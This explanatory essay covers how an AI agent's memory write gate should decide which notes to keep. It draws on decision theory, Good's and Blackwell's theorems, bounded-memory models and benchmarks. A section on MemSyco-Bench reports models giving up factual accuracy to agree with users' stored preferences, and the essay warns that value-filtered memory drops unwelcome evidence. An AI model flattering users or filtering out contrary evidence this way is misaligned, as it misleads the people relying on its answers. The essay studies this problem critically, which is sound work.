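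Schubert and colleagues inferred these learning rates from choices, but a habit of repeating the last choice could produce a similar pattern. They also trained small networks from scratch to maximize their winnings in such games, and the networks developed the same asymmetries. Learning unevenly may therefore be a good way to win at slot machines, even if it makes estimates of their payouts less accurate.

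Newer models don't all lean in one direction. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance that something would go well, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the chance that it wouldn't. They scored each model by

skew = P(good outcome) + P(bad outcome) − 100,

with both probabilities in percent. A consistent model scores zero. Fourteen models had average scores between +4.2 and +16.6, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the actual rate, every model repeated it and the skew was zero, much as people's wishes hardly affected the probabilities they stated for cards with known odds.

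A positive skew may have little to do with optimism, however. A model gets one whenever its two answers add up to more than 100, which would also happen if it overestimated whichever outcome the question named, including failure. Cho and Koshiyama look for this by comparing each average answer with 50 percent, but the scenarios are invented, so there are no true probabilities to compare with.

Their most useful result for designers comes from comparing 11 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training lowered the skew in all five models of the Qwen family and raised it in all four of the Llama family. Whatever the skew measures, training can change it, so two agents with the same gate but different training could read their notes differently.

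In medicine, models seem to react more strongly to bad news than to good. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports how models revised their estimates of a patient's risk as new evidence came in. Strong evidence that the patient was getting worse moved the estimates by 19.65 percentage points more than matching evidence of improvement, and subtle evidence by 4.78 points more. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. Perhaps the models treat a missed decline as a worse mistake than a false alarm. That would justify acting cautiously, but it would distort an estimate of risk.

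Models can also be both stubborn and easily swayed. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model became more confident in an answer when it could see that it had given that answer before. But when advice contradicted its answer, it changed its confidence about two and a half times as much as an ideal reasoner would. It gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight. An agent whose memory contains its own past recommendations might therefore cling to them until the first complaint, and then overreact to it.

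These results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be averaged to show that language models read their notes without bias. But they make it unsafe to assume that a model will read its notes as a hopeful person would, or that one correction would suit every model.

### Stored preferences that override facts

An agent's memory often contains a user's opinions and tastes, and these can influence its answers to factual questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy. Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, and here the agent can do so even if the user expresses no view in the current conversation, because it has one stored in memory.

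In a preliminary test, researchers placed a natural-sounding but mistaken memory before a factual question, such as a user's memory of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1 to 40.2 percent, and the share of its answers that followed the user's mistake rose from 24.3 to 52.3 percent.

The full benchmark hides such memories in long conversations, and a memory system selects what to extract and retrieve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3 percent of factual questions correctly without memory, and between 56 and 63 percent with each of seven memory systems. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 49.1 percent to between 26 and 36 percent.

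Another part of the benchmark is very close to the case of the favourite deployment tool. The conversation contains both a user's preference and verified evidence against it, such as a favourite laptop and the better specifications of a rival. The agent should go by the evidence. Xiang and colleagues checked which of the two each system had retrieved for Qwen3-8B:

| Memory system | Preference only | Evidence only | Both | Accuracy with both |
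|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 89.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 51.5% | 3.3% | 40.5% | 36.4% |
| A-Mem | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 25.9% |

LightMem usually supplied the preference without the evidence, and in those cases the agent never gave the right answer. A gate that favours preferences would produce this result, whether or not its designers intended it, but the figures don't show whether LightMem failed to store the evidence or failed to find it later. A-MAC, which favours preferences over temporary states, could lose evidence in the same way.

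With A-Mem, the agent always had both but still answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. Nothing relevant was missing, so a gate can't have caused those errors. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.6 percent correctly with A-Mem but only 4.3 percent with LightMem. The better model made up for a misleading preference but could do little about missing evidence.

General warnings had mixed effects on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An instruction to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy on these conflicts by 31.6 points when it had the whole conversation in its context. But the same instruction cut its accuracy by 13 to 21 points on questions where it should have used the user's preferences, such as requests for a recommendation. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy in all four setups tested.

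The preferences in this benchmark belong to the user, not the agent, and they don't decide what enters memory. The agent may follow them because training has taught it to please people. Still, the results show that a stored preference can change a factual answer, and that losing contrary evidence makes the error far worse. A value filter that kept the owner's tastes and dropped the facts that conflict with them would put the agent in the same position as LightMem did.

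### The test that is missing

The researchers who filtered memory by outcome counted how many tasks an agent solved. Yang scored conclusions against known facts, but didn't filter memory. A direct test would change only the values used to filter memory, expose every copy of the agent to the same events, and score the probabilities each copy then states. None of the studies reviewed here includes one.

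Combining the partial results can't replace it, because two steps are unknown. One is how strongly a language model would favour agreeable outcomes when scoring notes against a value profile. It might favour successes three to one, as the supplier's gate did, or it might score successes and failures almost alike because both concern a topic the profile mentions.

The other is how the agent would interpret the notes that remain. An agent that only counted the surviving notes about the supplier would forecast a failure rate of 12.5 percent. But language models often don't just count. In Nakayashiki's experiment, a lesson from one unlucky failure sometimes outweighed a long log, and the clinical models overreacted to bad news. A model of this kind might give the few remaining failures so much weight that its forecast reached or exceeded the true rate of 30 percent. A model that learned as Claude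 v1.3 did at the slot machines would forecast a rate even lower than 12.5 percent.

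## Which memories are worth keeping: the value of information

False beliefs cost the shop money only when they lead its agent to make worse choices. Decision theorists judge evidence in the same way, defining the value of information as how much better an agent expects its choices to turn out with the information than without it. By this measure, a write gate can safely drop a note that would never change a choice, but it should try to keep one that could prevent an expensive mistake.

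### What an inspection is worth

Suppose the shop buys a packing machine, and each morning the agent decides whether to run it. The machine is safe on 90 percent of mornings. Running it earns 10 if it is safe and costs 60 if it isn't, and leaving it off earns nothing. Running it earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 on average, so if the agent knows only this, it runs the machine every day.

Now suppose an inspector who never makes mistakes checks the machine each dawn and leaves a note saying whether it is safe. The agent runs the machine only on safe mornings and earns an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 a day, so the inspection is worth 9 − 3 = 6 a day.

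The note is valuable only on dangerous mornings, because on safe ones the agent would have run the machine anyway. It saves 60 on a dangerous morning, and one morning in ten is dangerous, so it is worth an average of 6 a day.

Less reliable evidence is worth less, and sometimes nothing. Running the machine is worthwhile if the chance that it is safe is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. If a warning light that is right 80 percent of the time replaces the inspector, a danger signal lowers the chance that the machine is safe from 90 to 69 percent, so the agent leaves it off. With this light the agent earns 6 on average, so the light is worth 3. A danger signal from a light that is right only 60 percent of the time would lower the chance to exactly 6/7, where running the machine and leaving it off are equally good. The agent therefore gains nothing by obeying this light, even though it provides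 evidence about the machine.

### Why free evidence doesn't hurt a good reasoner

Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to justify the idea that an agent should use all its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem through a 1957 paper by A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined a bet on a horse named Eclipse. We can calculate its chance of winning from just the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything we know. Ayer was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. Both answers are correct on that view, so he asked why we should bet according to the second.

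In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of an act's results, weighted by their probabilities) can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it acts. Schwarz gives a short version of the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, roughly as follows.

1. An agent has to choose one of several acts, and it can first make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Write P(E) for the probability of a result and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A given that result.

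2. If the agent chooses without looking, the expected utility of an act is its average over the possible results, Σ P(E) × EU(A | E). Call the act with the highest average A*.

3. If the agent looks first, it can choose the best act for whichever result it finds. Before looking, it therefore expects Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E), where "max" picks the best act for each result.

4. A* is one of the available acts, so for every result the best act is at least as good as A*. The average in step 3 is therefore at least as high as the average for A*.

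An agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking. The two averages are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result, as with the 60 percent warning light.

The proof is about new evidence, but Ayer had asked about evidence we already have. Good replied that we can think of our existing evidence as a record and consulting it as another observation. This is literally true for an AI agent, because its evidence is in a file that it can choose to read. If storing, finding and reading notes used no resources, an agent that reasons well would have no grounds for discarding any of them, however unwelcome.

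Good wasn't the first to prove something like this. Torsell describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1954 proof by L. J. Savage, and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one argument, Hosiasson assumes that the agent's probabilities match how often things really happen, and concludes that an agent with more evidence will actually gain at least as much. In another, she drops this assumption and concludes only that the agent's expected gain, calculated from its own probabilities, will be at least as high.

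The difference matters if a selective memory has already distorted those probabilities. Suppose the agent now believes that the machine is safe on 99 percent of mornings. It will value the inspection at 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 a day, when the true value is 6. If the inspector charges 1 a day, the agent will cancel the inspections and lose the evidence that could have corrected its belief.

### A filtered record is never more informative

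Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none. To compare a full record with a filtered one, we need a result that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Blackwell called any source of evidence an experiment if the chance of each report depends on the state of the world. The inspector, the warning light and a memory file are all experiments in this sense. In *The Value and Cost of Information*, Tamuz (2026) defines one experiment as dominating another if an agent can expect to do at least as well with the first in every decision problem, whatever the agent's initial beliefs and goals.

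Blackwell's theorem states that one experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when we could produce the second's results from the first's by discarding information or adding noise, without knowing anything more about the world. Statisticians call this garbling. Half of the theorem is easy to see, because an agent with the original result can garble it and then follow any rule that works with the garbled one, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. An agent with only the garbled result usually can't recover the original, because garbling destroys information.

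If a write gate decides what to keep using only the agent's observations, the agent's profile and perhaps some chance, the filtered record is a garbling of the full one and can't be more informative. It is equally informative only if the gate discards nothing that matters.

Xiong and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their agents did better with a strict gate than with a full record. But that gate used the correct answers, which were not in the agents' records, so it added information as well as removing some. The agents also copied their records instead of weighing them as evidence.

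A gate can also shrink a record without losing anything useful. If the supplier's 100 orders are alike and independent, the tally "70 on time, 30 late" is as informative about its failure rate as 100 separate notes.

Losing information doesn't have to lead to false beliefs either. In one of QuantEcon's examples, an agent starts out thinking that two states of the world are equally likely. A report that is right 80 percent of the time moves its probability for one state to 80 or 20 percent, while a report that is right 60 percent of the time moves it only to 60 or 40 percent. The less accurate report leaves the agent less certain, but in both cases its probability still averages 50 percent. Likewise, an agent that reads a filtered record and knows exactly how the gate works will be less certain on average but not miscalibrated, so its world model is incomplete but not corrupt in the terms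 set out earlier.

Blackwell's ordering can't rank every pair of records. If one gate keeps only notes about suppliers and another keeps only notes about couriers, we can't produce either record from the other. Which is better depends on the decisions the agent will face.

### Good news, bad news and silence

In this version of the packing machine example, the perfect inspector's note has to pass a write gate before the agent reads it. The table shows the agent's average daily earnings.

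| What the gate keeps | Naive reader | Reader that knows the gate |
|---|---|---|
| all notes | 9 | 9 |
| only good news | 3 | 9 |
| half of the good news and no bad news | 3 | 4.5 |
| only bad news | 9 | 9 |
| nothing | 3 | 3 |

If the gate drops bad news, a naive reader who finds no note on a dangerous morning assumes that nobody inspected the machine, falls back on its estimate of 90 percent and runs it. It earns no more than it would without an inspector. A reader that knows the gate drops bad news infers danger from the missing note and leaves the machine off, so the filtering doesn't reduce its earnings.

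Inferring danger from a missing note works less well when notes also go missing for other reasons. If the gate loses half of the good news as well, then 55 of every 100 mornings have no note, and the machine is safe on 45 of those, or 82 percent. That is slightly too low to justify running it, so the agent leaves it off whenever there is no note. The agent avoids every accident but misses 45 safe mornings, and its average falls to 4.5.

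The gate that keeps only bad news does no harm even to a naive reader, because the agent runs the machine anyway when it has no news. But news is valuable because it changes what the agent does, and in other cases only good news does that. If the machine were safe on only 80 percent of mornings, running it without news would lose 4 on average, so the agent would normally leave it off. A note of danger would then change nothing, so a gate could drop all the bad news without the agent losing anything. A note that the machine is safe would let the agent earn 10, so if a gate dropped all the good news, a naive reader would lose the full 8 a day that inspections are worth.

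In these examples the agent knows from another source, such as the manufacturer, how often the machine is safe. If the agent had to work this out from notes containing only bad news, it would conclude that the machine is always dangerous. The same notes can therefore be perfect for deciding whether to run the machine today but badly misleading for deciding whether to replace it.

### Where real agents break the theorem's premises

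Good's proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly on whatever it observes. With a filtered memory, finding no note is also an observation, but a naive reader ignores it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that reader, and a filtered memory can leave it worse off than no memory. In the supplier example, an agent that starts with the correct failure rate and never reads a note will always buy the backup. If it keeps reading notes from the biased gate, it will eventually stop buying the backup and lose money.

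The agent must also choose the best act once it has the evidence. Some language models that Nakayashiki tested chose the worse tool even though they had the complete log. People may avoid information because they expect to give in to temptation later.

Knowing something can change what an act is worth. Schwarz gives the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but would prefer the biography after learning who the villain is. The reader sensibly refuses a free plot summary. Good's proof excludes such cases by assuming that an act has the same value in a given state of the world whether or not the agent has the information.

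Schwarz's other counterexamples involve someone who predicts what the agent will do. In one, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them, and puts a dollar in that box. If you simply choose, you get the dollar. Suppose a friend offers you a note about which box holds the dollar, and you are 90 percent confident that the note is right. If you read it, you will take the box it names, and your expected gain falls to 90 cents. (This assumes causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about.) Shops rarely face such predictors, but people do respond to what others know about them. For example, a supplier might offer better terms to a customer that keeps no record of the supplier's late deliveries.

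Good also assumed that the agent becomes certain of what it observes, but the theorem doesn't need this. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the theorem to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on such evidence. An unreliable note can therefore still be worth reading, as long as the agent gives it no more weight than its reliability warrants.

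The premise that matters most for designing a write gate is that keeping evidence uses no resources. This fails in practice because memory is limited, so the gate has to judge which notes are worth the space they take up.

### What a limited memory should hold

Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), argue that human forgetting is a sensible response to the same problem. A system that manages a huge stock of memories can't keep all of them within easy reach, so it should favour the ones it is most likely to need. They call the chance that a person will need a particular memory now its need probability. In their account, the mind considers memories in order of need probability, and stops when

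C > p × G,

where C is the cost of considering one more memory, p is its need probability and G is the gain from retrieving the right one.

Anderson and Schooler couldn't follow people around to see what they needed to remember, so they used three written records: two years of *New York Times* headlines, transcripts of people talking to children, and almost five years of Anderson's email. They counted each appearance of a word or a sender as a demand on someone's memory. They then checked how well its appearances in the previous 100 days, or the previous 100 utterances to a child, predicted the next one.

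Frequent use was an excellent guide. A word that had appeared in the headlines on half of the previous 100 days had about a 50 percent chance of appearing the next day. For the children's data, the chance was 0.76 times the past share, and for email 0.9 times. The odds also fell as more time passed since the last use, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. For headlines, they were proportional to

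(days since last use)^(−0.73),

so a word last seen 30 days ago had about a twelfth of the odds of one seen yesterday. Human forgetting follows a curve of the same general shape.

None of the three records fitted an exponential curve, in which the odds fall by the same fraction every day. Yet Bhardwaj's system and A-MAC both use one. A-MAC gives a 30-day-old note about a thousandth of the recency mark it gives a one-day-old note. If an agent's needs follow the same pattern as headlines, this rule undervalues old notes. But recency is only one of A-MAC's five marks, and a coding agent's needs may follow a different pattern.

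Anderson and Schooler's data concern only p, but a memory's value also depends on G. Suppose an agent has room for one more note. The first candidate would come up in half of the agent's sessions and save 1 unit each time, so it is worth 0.5 per session. The second, a warning never to call the production database directly, would matter in one session out of 50 but save 200 units, so it is worth 4 per session. A gate that selects notes by how often searches retrieve them would keep the first, which is worth less.

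For a note in a memory file, G is the value of information in the decision where the agent would use the note. This value depends on the agent's goals, so even a purely practical gate has to refer to them. It also depends on what else is in memory, since a tenth copy of the same warning adds nothing.

### The best use of a very small memory

When memory is scarce enough, even an ideal agent may look biased. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003) studies an agent that must decide which of two equally likely states of the world is true. It receives a long series of independent reports, each right with the same probability, and doesn't know when it will have to answer. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. The agent can't store the reports and remembers only its position on a scale of N steps, from most confident in one state to most confident in the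 other.

Wilson works out the best rule for an agent that expects many reports before it has to answer. Under this rule, the agent starts in the middle of a scale and moves one step in the direction each report supports. When it reaches either end, it ignores nearly all contrary reports.

The agent is most likely to be right at the ends of the scale, so it does best to spend most of its time there. But if it never left an end, its position would show only which end it reached first. With a five-step scale and reports that are right 60 percent of the time, an agent that moved on every contrary report would be right about 73 percent of the time over a long series, and one that never left an end would be right about 69 percent of the time. With Wilson's rule, the agent's accuracy approaches 84 percent.

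The rule produces several familiar biases, including polarisation. Suppose one agent starts at step 2 and another at step 4, and both receive the same four reports: one for the lower state, then two for the higher, then one for the lower. The first agent drops to step 1 and almost certainly ignores the rest. The second drops to step 3, climbs to step 5 and almost certainly ignores the last report. The evidence was evenly balanced, but both agents are now more convinced of what they already believed. The 2014 version also derives this polarisation and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

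None of this supports a gate that favours good news. The agent in Wilson's model has no reason to prefer either state, and its rule treats the two alike, protecting whatever the agent already believes. When some reports are stronger than others, the best rule uses only the strongest kind for each state, so it selects reports by the strength of their evidence.

An AI agent's memory is also far larger than the one in this example. With 25 steps instead of five, Wilson's formula gives an accuracy above 99.99 percent. A computer can store a position on that scale in five bits, so limited memory is a weak reason for a biased answer to a single yes-or-no question.

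Limited memory is more of a problem when there are many possibilities to track. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) extends this type of model to any number of possible states. The agent's choices are close to ideal if its memory is large compared with the number of states, but an agent with a small memory may do best to ignore some states completely, especially those that seemed unlikely from the start or for which the evidence is weak. One example is a confident person who never considers that their own ability might be low, and uses their team's results only to learn about a teammate. Two such people can go on blaming each other no matter how many of the same results they both see.

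This looks like the overconfidence that selective memory produced in Fudenberg and colleagues' co-worker example, but it has a different cause. Leung's agent drops possibilities because the memory needed to track them is better used elsewhere. This argument doesn't justify dropping possibilities because they are unpleasant, unless they also happen to be improbable or hard to learn about.

### Learning which notes an agent will need

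A practical gate has to estimate a note's usefulness before anyone knows what questions will come up. Chen and Cheng tested how well a weighted sum of seven factors can do this. The factors are emotional intensity, relevance to the goal, alignment with a value profile, relevance to the user, usefulness for tasks, reliability, and past use. A program set the weights by changing them at random and keeping the changes that preserved more of the evidence the agent would need.

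The test used 479 cases from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Each history has about 500 turns and is followed by a question. The benchmark marks the turns that contain the evidence for the answer. Each rule could select up to 30 percent of the turns to keep, without using the question.

| Rule | Needed evidence kept |
|---|---|
| learned weights | 77.0% |
| equal weights | 65.7% |
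| relevance to the user only | 51.8% |
| reliability only | 49.7% |
| recency only | 36.8% |
| random choice | 30.0% |
| relevance to the session's topic only | 28.6% |
| emotional intensity only | 20.1% |

A rule that could see the question in advance preserved 97.9 percent of the evidence using only similarity to the question. Chen and Cheng point out that such a test measures search rather than forgetting, because a real agent has to decide what to drop before it hears the question.

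Reliability received the largest weight (0.64). The program measured it mainly by whether the user or the model had made the statement. Emotional intensity came next (0.55), although it did worse than chance on its own. It measures the strength of a feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, so this result doesn't support keeping good news over bad. Relevance to the user received a weight of 0.23, and relevance to the session's topic received none.

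These results also provide no evidence for or against a value profile, because Chen and Cheng had no profile to compare the notes with and held value alignment at zero throughout the test. They also left out usefulness for tasks, which would have required a language model as judge, and past use, which would have required a log of searches.

A separate test with artificial data did include value alignment. Each case had four useful notes and 16 distractors. The useful notes were old, but scored high on relevance to the goal, usefulness and reliability. The researchers gave the distractors high scores for value alignment and relevance to the user, so that these factors would mislead. Equal weights preserved 62 percent of the useful notes. Learning reduced the weight on value alignment to 0.09, and the learned weights preserved all the useful notes in 60 new cases.

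This shows that the program can learn to discount a misleading factor. It doesn't show that value alignment is misleading in practice, because the researchers built the data to make it misleading. The program also didn't remove every false cue, since relevance to the user kept a weight of 1.01.

Both tests measure how much useful evidence survives, but not what the agent then answers or believes. A high score doesn't guarantee a fair sample. If a question needs only one recent failure as evidence, a gate can pass the test by keeping that note, even if it drops every success the agent would need to judge how common failures are.

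### Which value filters are worth having

Of the four meanings of a value filter set out at the start, *relevance to goals* has the clearest support from the value of information. A note is worth keeping only if it could affect a decision, and the agent's goals largely determine which decisions it will face. But the gate should consider lasting goals, not just the subject of the current conversation, because that subject didn't help to predict what Chen and Cheng's users would ask about later.

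*Size of the stakes* also has support, because it determines how much a note helps the agent when it needs one. But the gate should judge the stakes by each note's subject, because if it keeps only records of damage, the agent may make good decisions about an immediate danger but overestimate how often things go wrong, as with the packing machine.

The calculation of a note's value includes what the agent gains or loses by acting, but not how pleasant the news is. When the machine was safe on 90 percent of mornings, a gate that selected for good news would have kept the notes that changed nothing and dropped every note that could save 60. For the less safe machine, it would have kept the right notes, but only by luck.

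*Conformity to a profile* is supported as a reason to keep a memory only when it helps predict what the agent will need. An agent whose profile favours a deployment tool will probably make many decisions about that tool, so it should keep both favourable and unfavourable notes about it. A gate that keeps only notes that agree with the profile will tend to drop the most valuable ones, because the agent will use its favourite tool anyway unless it learns of a reason not to. The agent needs the record of successes to judge how common failures are, but only evidence against the tool can lead it to a better choice.

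## Why beliefs and desires are kept apart, and how far they can be

An agent's memory can never be entirely free of values, because its goals help to determine which notes are worth keeping. A rule can still let goals decide which questions the agent keeps notes on, but not which answers it keeps. The usual defence of this rule, which may seem arbitrary, is that beliefs and desires do different jobs, and that an agent which mixes them does both badly.

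### Two kinds of list

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their *direction of fit*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups believing with suspecting and expecting, and desiring with wishing and hoping. Attitudes in the first group should match the world, while those in the second are satisfied when the world matches them.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes the standard illustration, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys, and the list and the record may contain exactly the same words. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

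The shop's agent has orders, which state what it wants, and a delivery log, which records what arrived. If it orders ten boxes and eight arrive, it should ask the supplier for two more and record eight in the log. A gate that keeps only the delivery notes that match the order selects log entries by what the agent wanted, so the log would omit this delivery.

The philosopher Michael Smith tried to turn the metaphor into a test. Roughly, a belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when the person perceives a wet road, while a desire for a dry road tends to survive that perception and move the person to do something about it. Sobel and Copp reply that a driver on a hot day may see what look like puddles ahead and still believe the road is dry. Counting only the perceptions that the driver trusts would make the definition circular, because trusting a perception already involves believing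 something. Some desires also fail the test, as when a fair-weather fan stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing.

These cases show how hard it is to define belief and desire by their direction of fit. Still, Sobel and Copp agree that we judge the two by different standards, and the argument against value filters relies only on that. They also point out that contrary facts don't dislodge a belief unless the person takes them in. A write gate can keep an agent from taking them in. If the gate drops every note of a failed deployment, the agent's belief that its tool is reliable can survive any number of failures, as a desire would.

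### A value counted twice

Decision theory builds the distinction into its arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the version that L. J. Savage published in 1954. States are features of the world that the agent is unsure about and can't control. Outcomes are the good and bad things that may happen. An act assigns an outcome to each state, and its expected utility is

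U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where P(s) is the agent's probability for state s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of the outcome that act f has in that state. Beliefs enter through P and desires through u. Savage also required that the size of a prize make no difference to which of two events the agent would rather bet on.

The first premise of the argument for separation is that a value which also moves the probability counts twice. Suppose the shop can bid for a contract worth 10. Preparing the bid costs 4, and its true chance of success is 0.3. On average, the bid loses 1:

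0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1

If the agent wants the contract so much that it puts the chance at 0.5, the bid seems to gain 1:

0.5 × 10 − 4 = +1

The figure of 10 already includes everything that makes the contract attractive. If an agent also raises the probability because the contract is attractive, it counts that attractiveness twice.

An agent with the correct probability would also make the bid if it valued the contract at 16.7, but it could differ from the hopeful agent in other decisions that depend on the same probability. Suppose each can pay 3.5 to reserve replacement work, which would be worth 6 if the bid failed and nothing if it won. The true chance of failure is 0.7, so the reservation is worth 4.2 and both should buy it. The agent that only overvalues the contract would buy it, but the hopeful agent thinks the reservation is worth only 3 and declines.

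A gate can shift the probability this far without anyone intending it. It only has to keep notes of wins at about 2.3 times the rate it keeps notes of losses for a history of 30 wins and 70 losses to look even.

### When choices don't reveal beliefs

This premise assumes that an agent's probabilities and utilities are distinct, but several results in decision theory make that less obvious.

Suppose the shop's agent is equally happy with a voucher that pays 100 euros if the supplier is late and one that pays 100 euros if the supplier is on time. If a euro is worth the same to it either way, it thinks the two events are equally likely. But if the shop is short of cash whenever a delivery is late, so that a euro is worth three times as much then, the same indifference implies a 25 percent chance of a late delivery, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Utility that varies in this way is called *state-dependent*.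 Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-dependent utilities*, note that the "unique" probability in theories like Savage's depends on which outcomes we treat as having the same value in every state. Treating different outcomes as constant can yield a different probability and a different utility.

Savage's theory requires an outcome to be equally desirable in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lemonade, which is better on a hot day than on a cold one. To keep its value constant, we have to describe the outcome as "drinking lemonade in hot weather". But the theory also requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one in which it drinks lemonade in hot weather on a cold day.

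Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids such nonsensical acts by making propositions the objects of both belief and desire. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given p:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

The drawback is that an agent's preferences may no longer determine its beliefs. The table shows two ways an observer can explain the same agent's preferences about tonight's deployment, with the value of the agent's present prospects set at zero.

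| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 70% |
| Desirability of success | +1.5 | +0.86 |
| Chance of failure | 60% | 30% |
| Desirability of failure | −1 | −2 |

Multiplying each probability in the first column by 1 + D/2, where D is the desirability beside it, and dividing D by the same amount gives the second column. The new desirability is higher whenever the old one was higher, so both explanations rank every proposition in the same order. A hopeful agent that dreads failure therefore has the same preferences as a gloomier one that minds failure less, even though in this example the two disagree about whether success is more likely than failure.

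This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that it may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. It also matters for tests of motivated belief, because an observer who sees only an agent's choices could attribute them to a biased forecast when a strong need explains them. But one explanation can still be more accurate than the other. If 40 of 100 such deployments succeed, a forecast of 40 percent is calibrated and one of 70 percent is too high. An AI agent can also state its probabilities, which gives an observer further evidence about its beliefs.

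Neither result justifies a gate that keeps successes more readily than failures. State-dependent utility does support some selection by subject. If mistakes do more harm when cash is short, the agent should keep more notes about those periods, whether the news is good or bad.

### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) raises another objection, from the philosophy of science. It argues that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes *inductive risk*.

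The point has a simple formula. If wrongly accepting a claim costs a and wrongly rejecting it costs b, the agent should accept the claim when its probability is above

a / (a + b)

Suppose wrongly declaring a release safe for the live shop does 95 units of harm, and wrongly holding it back does 5. The agent should be at least 95 percent sure before it declares the release safe. On a test server, where both mistakes do 5 units of harm, it needs to be only 50 percent sure. A release with an 80 percent chance of being safe can go on the test server but not on the live shop. The stakes change what the agent does, but the probability stays at 80 percent.

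Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the claim that this probability is right. Heather Douglas strengthened the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with studies of rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Anyone who classifies a borderline slide risks missing a danger or raising a false alarm, before anyone calculates a probability.

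An agent's memory also has ambiguous cases, like the borderline slides. Suppose that out of 100 deployments, 80 clearly succeed, 10 clearly fail and 10 end with an ambiguous error. If half of the ambiguous runs really failed, the true failure rate is 15 percent. The agent will estimate 20 percent if a cautious gate records every ambiguous run as a failure, and 10 percent if a lenient gate records them all as successes. If the gate can record "unclear, about even odds", the agent can recover the 15 percent and apply its caution later, when it decides whether to deploy.

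Douglas's later work distinguishes two roles for values that help here. In an indirect role, values determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In a direct role, they act as reasons for the conclusion itself, and she rejects this when someone is deciding what the evidence shows. (Defenders of moral encroachment go further than Rudner and hold that moral stakes can affect whether a belief is justified.)

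Inductive risk therefore justifies demanding more evidence for "safe" than for "unsafe" before an agent acts, and checking high-stakes subjects more carefully, but not letting a gate discard clear evidence on one side. A memory that can hold only verdicts, without degrees of confidence, is a harder case because it needs a threshold. Any threshold will bias the record, so the agent must also know what the threshold was.

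### Goals the agent doesn't have yet

The second premise is that beliefs have to serve goals the agent may acquire later. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, uses this idea to explain why someone has a practical reason to form accurate beliefs that are of no use today. Those beliefs may become useful later, and being accurate usually takes little effort. This reason is especially strong for an AI agent that serves an owner for years, since the owner can give it a new goal in a single sentence.

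Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, seems to count against separating beliefs from desires. DeepMind's MuZero program learned to play chess, Go and Atari games using an internal model. DeepMind trained that model to predict rewards, the value of positions and good moves, but not what the board or screen would look like. An agent with limited storage already has reason to drop notes that could never matter, and a model like MuZero's applies the same principle to the agent's whole picture of the world.

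Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea an exact form in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A model is value-equivalent to the world if, in every state,

E_model[ r + γ·v(s′) ] = E_world[ r + γ·v(s′) ]

for every policy in a chosen set and every function v in another chosen set. Here E is an average, r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, v(s′) is how good it is to be in that state, and γ discounts what comes later. The model may be wrong about anything that doesn't change these averages.

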